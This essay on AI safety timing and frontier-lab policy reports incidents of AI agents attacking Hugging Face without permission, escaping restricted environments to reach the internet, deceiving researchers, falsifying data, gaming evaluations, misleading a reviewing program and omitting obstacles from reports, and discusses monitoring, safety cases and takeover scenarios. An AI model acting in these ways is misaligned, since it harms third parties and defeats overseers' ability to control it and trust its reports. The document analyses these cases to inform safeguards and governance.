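There were other cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. UA.News reports that in AISI's cybersecurity trials, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without the researchers' permission in 10 of 122 runs. Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended, which may have encouraged the agents to look for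 other methods. OpenAI points out that its models had reduced safeguards in outside tests like these, so the rate is little guide to ordinary use.

### What OpenAI paused and released

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using its most capable models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

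OpenAI paused training a second time on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI's most capable models now train on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

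Late in September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

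GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, less than two months later. It was OpenAI's first public release to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to do AI research. OpenAI found it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. The new model may still be better than the one it replaced, but holding back a release did not fully solve the problem.

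### Whether the warnings worked

An optimist can point out that the warnings came early enough for everyone to survive them, and that OpenAI acted on them. The company interrupted expensive training twice, gave up a planned release and cut its models off from the internet, without waiting for the public to agree that AI was dangerous. This counts against the idea that companies will ignore every sign short of catastrophe.

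The models' behaviour seems to have improved too. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploited loopholes in a test to get a high score without doing the work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two of Anthropic's Claude models. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes 62.8% of the time and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, so even if OpenAI and Anthropic have learned how to prevent this, some other developers have not.

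Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, is not reassured by such improvements. When particular kinds of misbehaviour drop from a high rate to almost zero, he suspects "whack-a-mole", in which a developer suppresses each symptom without fixing the cause. AISI's results partly support him. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on OpenAI's own re-creation of the conditions behind the July attack, but it still attacked outside targets in AISI's new simulation. However, it almost stopped doing so when the instructions were explicit, which suggests that at least part of the problem is how the model interprets permission.

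The repairs to OpenAI's security are also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI says its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. METR and Redwood reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

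OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September to find and close real escape routes. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* is therefore too dismissive when it argues that the pauses won't mean much if OpenAI can do most of the training for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra within a week. The length of a pause matters less than whether the developer finishes the work before resuming. But 11 days is only long enough for quick engineering fixes, and nobody will learn in that time how to stop models from recognising tests.

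OpenAI took longer to notice the warning than to act on it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and OpenAI took nine days to trace it to its own agents. If the attack had passed a point of no return in those three days, the investigation would have begun too late. The incident could still help people prevent another, but learning this way works only as long as each incident is survivable. If AI research is speeding up as METR found at Anthropic, models will advance further during each week an incident goes unnoticed.

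The known incidents are also a biased sample, because people can learn only from the ones they discover. The agents in July left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct their actions, and much of it was the agents' written reasoning. A more capable system that could control its reasoning and recognise when someone was watching would produce fewer warnings of this kind. A year without incidents could then mean that the models had become safer or harder to catch, and developers would need some other way to tell which.

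## How long safeguards take, and what can be left until later

After OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, it took more than five weeks to restart its largest training run under stricter security. Many other safeguards take much longer.

Starting late works only if the lead time is no longer than the intervention window. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to decide on, build and get working, and the evidence that persuades people to start arrives 10 months before the point of no return. They finish eight months too late. If they had done five months of the work in advance, they would have 13 months left to do. If developers also slowed down enough to push the point of no return back by three months, the window would be 13 months long, and the safeguard would be ready just in time. With L for the lead time, P for the part of it that people have worked off in advance,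 W for the window and D for the delay, the condition is:

L − P ≤ W + D

Not all early work counts towards P. Suppose a regulator needs 12 months to get a law passed, then 6 months to hire staff, who then need 3 months to write tests. Writing the tests early saves 3 of the 21 months, while passing the law early saves 12. Some steps can't be done early at all, such as testing a model that doesn't exist yet.

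The delay D requires someone who can slow development down, and that ability also takes time to build. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives this as another reason companies should probably slow down now.

Nobody knows the lead time L or the window W beforehand. If the window is equally likely to last 6, 12 or 24 months and the lead time is 10 months, waiting leaves enough time in two of the three cases. Cutting the lead time to 5 months makes waiting safe in all three, but cutting it to 7 doesn't help, because 7 months is still too long for the 6-month window. People may also misjudge how much of the window is left. According to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had failed to anticipate significant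 accelerations in its own development and might miss future ones.

### How long safeguards have taken

A company can stop its own work within days, and simple repairs don't take much longer. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days. Anthropic has since chosen a longer delay, though no incident prompted it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a 30 November post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

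Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The time available for safeguards ends when the first developer reaches a dangerous system, so a delay by one company adds time only if that company is in the lead.

Safeguards that require research take months. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to find holes in its protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse with an internal method at least as effective as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the start as 19 February and the finish as 6 October, about seven and a half months later and well ahead of the target date. The early finish is encouraging, but Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal covered only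 one way of testing one type of protection. Securing model weights against a foreign state is a much larger job because it involves chips, buildings and staff vetting as well as software. It probably takes years, though this is a guess.

Laws can take longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026, about 64 months after the proposal. Agreeing the text took roughly 40 of those months, and phasing it in took the other 24.

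Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that pace, the length would double 16 times in the 64 months between the Commission's proposal and the date it could enforce the rules, a 65,536-fold increase. AI that could manage one-minute tasks at the start of that period would manage tasks of about 1,100 hours by the end, more than half a year of full-time work.

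This is an illustration, not a forecast or a history of those years, because progress was slower for most of the period. With a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's average for 2019 to 2025, the one-minute tasks would double only nine times, to about eight and a half hours. A system also doesn't become 65,536 times as dangerous when its tasks get that much longer. The Act is an imperfect guide to how long the next law will take, too. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so those rules took less than 64 months, and nobody was treating the Act as an emergency measure.

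Narrower laws can be faster. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had backed transparency laws in California and New York the year before, because a detailed law written ahead of time was likely to create pointless paperwork and miss the most serious risks. Transparency laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which helps legislators write more precise rules later. This order is sensible, but it means passing laws twice, and New York's first law does not take effect until January 2027.

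Governments can also act almost immediately. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter placing two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export control. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive that his staff had got round Fable 5's safeguards.

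Officials could move this fast because they already had export-control powers and did not have to wait for Congress. Anthropic could also withdraw the models from the computers they ran on. The order would have achieved little if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. It also cut off American customers it did not cover. To act both quickly and precisely, a government has to work out beforehand whom an order should affect and how the company would carry it out.

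International agreements are usually the slowest safeguards to put in place. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and set up the International Atomic Energy Agency 11 years after Baruch's proposal. In an interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei said that joint oversight of AI by several democracies would be "the work of years". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says that AI arms control might be imperative but difficult to achieve.

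| Safeguard | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Using an existing power to withdraw a model | US export control, June 2026 | Almost immediate once officials decided |
| Pausing to repair known flaws | OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days |
| Delaying training to improve security and alignment | Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks |
| Developing a better way to test protections | Anthropic, February to October 2026 | 7½ months |
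| Passing a broad law and being able to enforce it | EU AI Act | About 64 months |
| Setting up international inspection | Nuclear energy, 1946 to 1957 | 11 years |

These are single cases, and they are biased towards success because safeguards that were never completed, such as Baruch's plan, have no lead time to record. But people might work much faster if they were frightened. Even so, completing a new treaty with inspectors within a year or two would take an extraordinary effort.

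### Leaving the safety work to AI

The strongest objection to starting early is that later AI could do most of the work. If AI makes research ten times faster, a safety problem that would take people ten years to solve might take AI systems one. If those systems are coming soon, waiting for them would save people years of slow work.

This would shorten some lead times far more than others. If a safeguard needs three years of research and two years of construction, negotiation and trials, making the research ten times faster cuts the total from 5 years to 2.3. Making it a hundred times faster saves only about three months more. The objection is therefore strongest for problems that consist mostly of research, and alignment may be one of them.

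There is now some evidence that AI can do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, tested this on ten known faults of AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed ways to retrain a small model and tried them out. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents had up to 48 hours and could see and build on each other's results.

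Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. If a model resisted 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. They used several tests for each fault and combined the scores so that a method got zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

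On all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, worked on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

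Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 tested. When scores are noisy, the top-scoring method of 150 will usually look better than it is. But a cheap system that can run 150 experiments over a weekend is useful even if its individual ideas are no better than a person's.

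In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

These results shorten the lead time for safeguards against faults that people already know how to measure, but they show much less about the faults that worry people most. A benchmark can detect flattery, but nobody has a reliable one for a model that behaves well only while it is weak. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research is more dangerous on such problems because people may not notice its mistakes. They add that alignment could fall behind capability if serious faults appear only when a model works for days at a time, since each experiment would then take days too.

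The agents also cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the winning methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable system that did try might succeed.

Skill at other kinds of research may not carry over to safety research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #194* (thezvi) that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

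If each generation of AI aligns the next, small errors could also accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its aims intact. After ten generations, the aims have about a 60% chance of still being intact (0.95^10). People could reduce this risk by checking each model before letting it work on the next, if they had time.

According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier away from research on future models for 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to guarantee more time for safeguards by requiring 60 to 90 days. If a new generation takes four months to build, a 90-day wait would stretch that to seven. The real delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could continue the research in the meantime. Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, so the newest model can start on that first. This is reasonable if people can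 check the work. Otherwise, the exemption relies on an untested model where a hidden mistake would do the most harm.

### Problems that arrive before the help does

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that even if AI systems solve alignment, we can't leave every other problem to them, because some problems will arrive before AI can help and some solutions will no longer be available by then. They accept that other work can wait. They think there is limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late, and that searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster.

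Seizing power is an example of an early problem. A president or the head of an AI company might be able to take control of a country with AI that is good at hacking and surveillance but not yet good enough to design better institutions. This could well happen before AI could take over by itself, because the AI would have the help of people who already had considerable power. If the attempt succeeded, whoever made it would control later and wiser AI systems, and nobody could use those systems to restore the previous government without that person's permission.

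Other solutions take years, and intelligence does little to speed them up, because politicians serve fixed terms and institutions need time to earn trust. Precedents can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and note that the last significant one went almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Norms for autonomous weapons are taking shape now, before anyone has a large army of them.

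Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and each cares more about getting some of the future's resources than about getting all of them. Each might value a share of those resources at ten times the square root of its percentage, so that having everything is worth 100, having 80% is worth about 89, and having 20% is worth about 45.

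Without an agreement, each country's prospects average 50 points. If they agree in advance that the winner will keep 80% and give the loser 20%, the average rises to 67, so both should sign. Once one of them has won, keeping the promise leaves it 11 points worse off and brings it no benefit.

The chance to make such a deal could disappear well before the end of the race, because on these figures a country does better by refusing once it puts its own chance of winning above about 81%. Even if the countries sign early, the winner must still be unable or unwilling to break its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this very challenging, and suggest that AI might help make such promises credible. If so, the two countries would need an AI they both trusted before either knew it would win.

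Other preparation lets AI start helping sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants working on sensitive matters in Britain and the United States often can't use the best publicly available models. Even an excellent AI adviser can't help a minister who isn't allowed to consult it, and changing procurement rules and training staff is dull work that takes years.

### Handing decisions to AI

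AI could also shorten lead times by taking over decisions from people, who are often the slowest part of the process. An AI system could read the evidence and order a shutdown in seconds. In late 2026, a public argument broke out over how much of this decision-making to hand to AI.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees thought people should in many cases safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that if AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to put it in charge leads to avoidable deaths. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman have publicly opposed handing over control.

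Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him arguing that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished governing people from doing tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. In the reply, most of which thezvi reprints, he also warned that people may not be able to trust AI's work on alignment, and said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

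So the leaders of these companies disagree less in principle than the headlines suggest. The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks, because a city can count crashes per million miles and take the cars off the road if they crash too often. Nobody can collect similar statistics on whether an AI should govern a country, and a country that let one govern might not be able to reverse the decision.

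But competition may lead companies to hand over control without deciding that they should, as in gradual disempowerment. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works there but was giving his own views, warns that owners will have a strong incentive to step back once human involvement only slows their company down. Distinguishing tasks from government doesn't help much here, because each company would hand over only tasks.

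The timing condition is also a problem for proposals to keep people in charge. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, suggests using well-behaved AI systems to monitor others and keep the dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. Mowshowitz likes the proposal, but notes in thezvi that it requires a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Amodei wants democratic control, yet Obsolete quotes him saying that he wouldn't ask legislatures to help write the principles for training Claude today, "because the legislative process is so slow". If legislatures are too slow to steer AI now, they will be even further behind when it moves faster, so they have reason to settle early which decisions must stay with people.

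### What has to come first

The right time to act depends on the safeguard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, recommends matching each measure to the kind of evidence it needs. Help for displaced workers, for example, can wait until the job market changes. The table applies the timing condition in the same way.

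| Measure | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reporting | First | People can't use a window they don't know has opened |
| Legal authority to stop a system or slow development, with a practised way of doing it | First | A new law can take years, while an existing power can work in a day |
| Security for the weights of a dangerous model | Before training the model | Nobody can recall stolen copies |
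| Limits on using AI to seize power, and agreements to share it | While nobody knows who will lead | A winner has little reason to agree |
| Letting officials use good AI advice | Early | Training and procurement are slow |
| Detailed technical standards for systems that don't exist yet | Can wait | Early rules are likely to miss the real risks |
| Retraining models to fix faults that people can measure | Can mostly wait | AI can already find useful methods within hours |
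| Help for displaced workers, and rules for nanotechnology | Can mostly wait | The need will become visible, or will probably come late |
| Alignment research on faults that nobody can measure | Disputed | AI might do it much faster, but people might not notice its mistakes |
| A general slowdown starting now | Disputed | It buys time for every other safeguard, but only if the leading developers all take part |
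| Letting AI make high-stakes decisions | Disputed | It removes human delay, perhaps permanently |

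## What would count as having a plan

Knowing which safeguards have to come first is different from having arranged for them. Forecasts and statements of principle can also look like plans, and Amodei's two essays on slowing AI contain examples of both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast doesn't specify any action. He also writes that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed, but an engineer can't work out from this principle whether to start a particular training run.

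In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its security and alignment work, is closer to a research agenda. If the company misses a goal, it has to say so publicly, but it doesn't have to stop anything.

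All four statements are useful, and Amodei makes more concrete proposals elsewhere in the essays. But someone could agree with all four and still not know what would happen when a dangerous model appeared.

### Six tests

A safety plan establishes in advance what measures will be taken, what will trigger them, who has the authority to act, and what resources will be available. The tests below check for these four things and for two others that a plan needs if people are to rely on it.

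1. A measurable trigger. Two people with the same evidence should agree on whether it has occurred. "The model breaks into our test network in 3 of 12 attempts" passes, and "the model shows worrying abilities" does not. If the trigger is vague, people may spend the intervention window arguing about whether it has opened.
2. A specified response. An engineer can carry out "disconnect the model and cancel its passwords" in an afternoon, whereas "take appropriate measures" is an instruction to hold a meeting.
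3. Someone with authority to order it. The people who run the computers must know whose order to obey. Ideally, this person should not lose a fortune by giving the order.
4. Resources ready beforehand. A rule that a dangerous model may run only in a highly secure data centre achieves little if the building will take two years to finish.
5. Outside verification. A company that has spent billions on a model has a strong reason to conclude that it falls just short of the threshold. Rivals also need evidence that the company has really slowed down before they will do the same.
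6. A condition for proceeding. Without one, a pause lasts until people get impatient, or for ever. A clear condition can also make a pause easier to start, because people who fear a permanent ban can see what would end it.

A plan can pass all six tests and still be bad, for example if its trigger is set far too high. The tests can also conflict with good judgement, because precise rules for machines that nobody has built will often be wrong, as Collingridge would have expected. Anthropic makes this objection in its own policy, where it says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. A reasonable compromise is to choose a crude trigger that will probably go off too early, and let people judge how long the response should last.

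### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and other developers followed with similar documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that such policies set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards are inadequate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped METR devise the idea, says these policies were originally meant to be a "forcing function". If a company may not train a certain kind of model until certain protections exist, everyone who wants the model has a reason to get the protections built.

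Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was roughly a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. The policy, now at version 3.4, explains that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the latter unilaterally.

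Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
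- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These commitments don't cover a close race against careless rivals, which may be the most dangerous case. Suppose two companies are equally advanced, neither can show that its model is safe, and both have adopted Anthropic's policy. The first commitment doesn't apply because neither company has a clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because neither has a rival with strong safety measures. Both can therefore follow the policy and keep developing their models. Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

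*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. I think that is right as far as it goes, since a pledge that everyone expects Anthropic to break would be worse than useless to anyone relying on it. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, lists the loss of the unilateral commitment among his complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi). Amodei answered him with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. The list is evidence of good intentions, but outsiders can't tell from it what the company will do next time.

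### A threshold that was crossed

Anthropic's most important trigger concerns AI research itself. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, AI is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if progress used to multiply effective compute by 9 each year, it would now have to multiply it by about 81.

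This is more precise than most such rules, but the comparison is partly with the pace Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic also revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. The July version makes clear that the speed test isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown. If ideas became so hard to find that people working without AI would progress at half the old pace, and AI restored the old pace, Anthropic would depend heavily on AI but the pace would not have doubled. This makes sense if the purpose is to detect an intelligence explosion, but it is less reassuring for someone who worries about people losing track of how their models are made.

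The trigger was soon tested in practice. In a stock market filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold but had not found any current model to be past it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The 10 November version of the filing said that investors should treat the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian article relaying Gizmodo. METR had published its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration five days earlier.

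So Anthropic did not choose a definition that let it avoid the problem, even just before selling shares to the public. It is harder to judge the policy's response, which consists of security research, logging and analysis of all critical development work, tests of Claude's alignment, and reports with outside review. Most of these are continuing programmes, and none requires Anthropic to stop. The policy's stricter advice for the whole industry calls for a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. That would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels.

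Anthropic did slow down that month. Besides delaying its next model, it paused the general release of new frontier models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step, which is to his credit, but Anthropic could also choose to speed up again.

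Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve. A risk report must have outside review if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk, or if the trust requests a review. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their criticisms unless the review is private, but they cannot stop Anthropic from going ahead.

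### Arguing that a system is safe

Anthropic now relies less on lists of required protections and more on arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, which require the developer to show that a system is safe rather than requiring a regulator to show that it is dangerous.

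*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to developing a system as well as deploying it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues, which would mean writing them earlier, when they are more useful.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its case about misaligned models rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Another is that it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic having noticed. A later claim is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

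Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the precautions work. The chance that the misalignment exists and the precautions fail is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. But both estimates could be wrong for the same reason, because a model that can recognise tests may pass the alignment tests and also behave well whenever it notices the monitoring. If this raised the chance of misalignment to 10% and the chance that the precautions fail to 80%, the risk would be 8%, ten times as high. Anthropic lists underestimating evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

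A safety case makes errors like this easier to find, because critics can attack a particular claim instead of a general impression of safety. According to thezvi, METR has questioned the method of one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. But a safety case stops a dangerous project only if someone can reject it. A developer that writes, judges and approves its own case has done some useful thinking, but it can still go ahead even if the case is weak.

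### OpenAI's framework and the White House accord

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has clearer triggers than Anthropic's policy in some areas, such as the Critical threshold for hacking. It calls for a halt at that level, which is also a stronger response on paper, but OpenAI only has to specify safeguards to end the halt, which is easier than making them work. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee.

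OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents, and Calvin complains that the one written for regulators contains nothing binding about internal use. If so, the rules that a government can enforce are weaker than those in the other document, which the company can rewrite.

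President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says it also advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies. These are useful foundations for a plan, but while an auditor can check whether a company kept its rules, somebody still has to write a rule about when to stop.

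| Test | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Partly. The main one relies on a pace nobody can observe | Partly. It defines dangerous abilities, but OpenAI judges the results | None among its main terms |
| Specified response | Partly. It lists safety work, but requires a delay only in certain competitive situations | Yes, on paper: a halt at the Critical level | Internal controls, which each company designs |
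| Authority | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from staff and oversight by a board committee | Each company |
| Resources ready | Partly. Some of the security work is still research | Partly. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards during 2026 | Auditors and board committees, once companies appoint them |
| Outside verification | Compulsory for some reports, without power to stop a model | Outside groups test models, but OpenAI decides | External auditor |
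| Condition for proceeding | A strong safety argument, unless competition removes the duty to wait | Safeguards that meet the Critical standard, as judged by OpenAI | None among its main terms |

The companies' documents do better on triggers than on authority. A company can write a good definition of danger by itself, but only a government can give an outsider the legal power to overrule the company.

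### Proposals for gaining time

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

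He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or cyberattacks from them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to people who ask what anyone would do with the time, but it applies better to alignment research than to laws and secure buildings. Those already took years in 2023, so an earlier start would have helped.

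Anthropic has taken the first step. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. But METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no regulator behind it that can give the company orders. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz adds that companies give less access than they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

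The second step is harder, because competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In November he proposed a law with five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside companies, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing.

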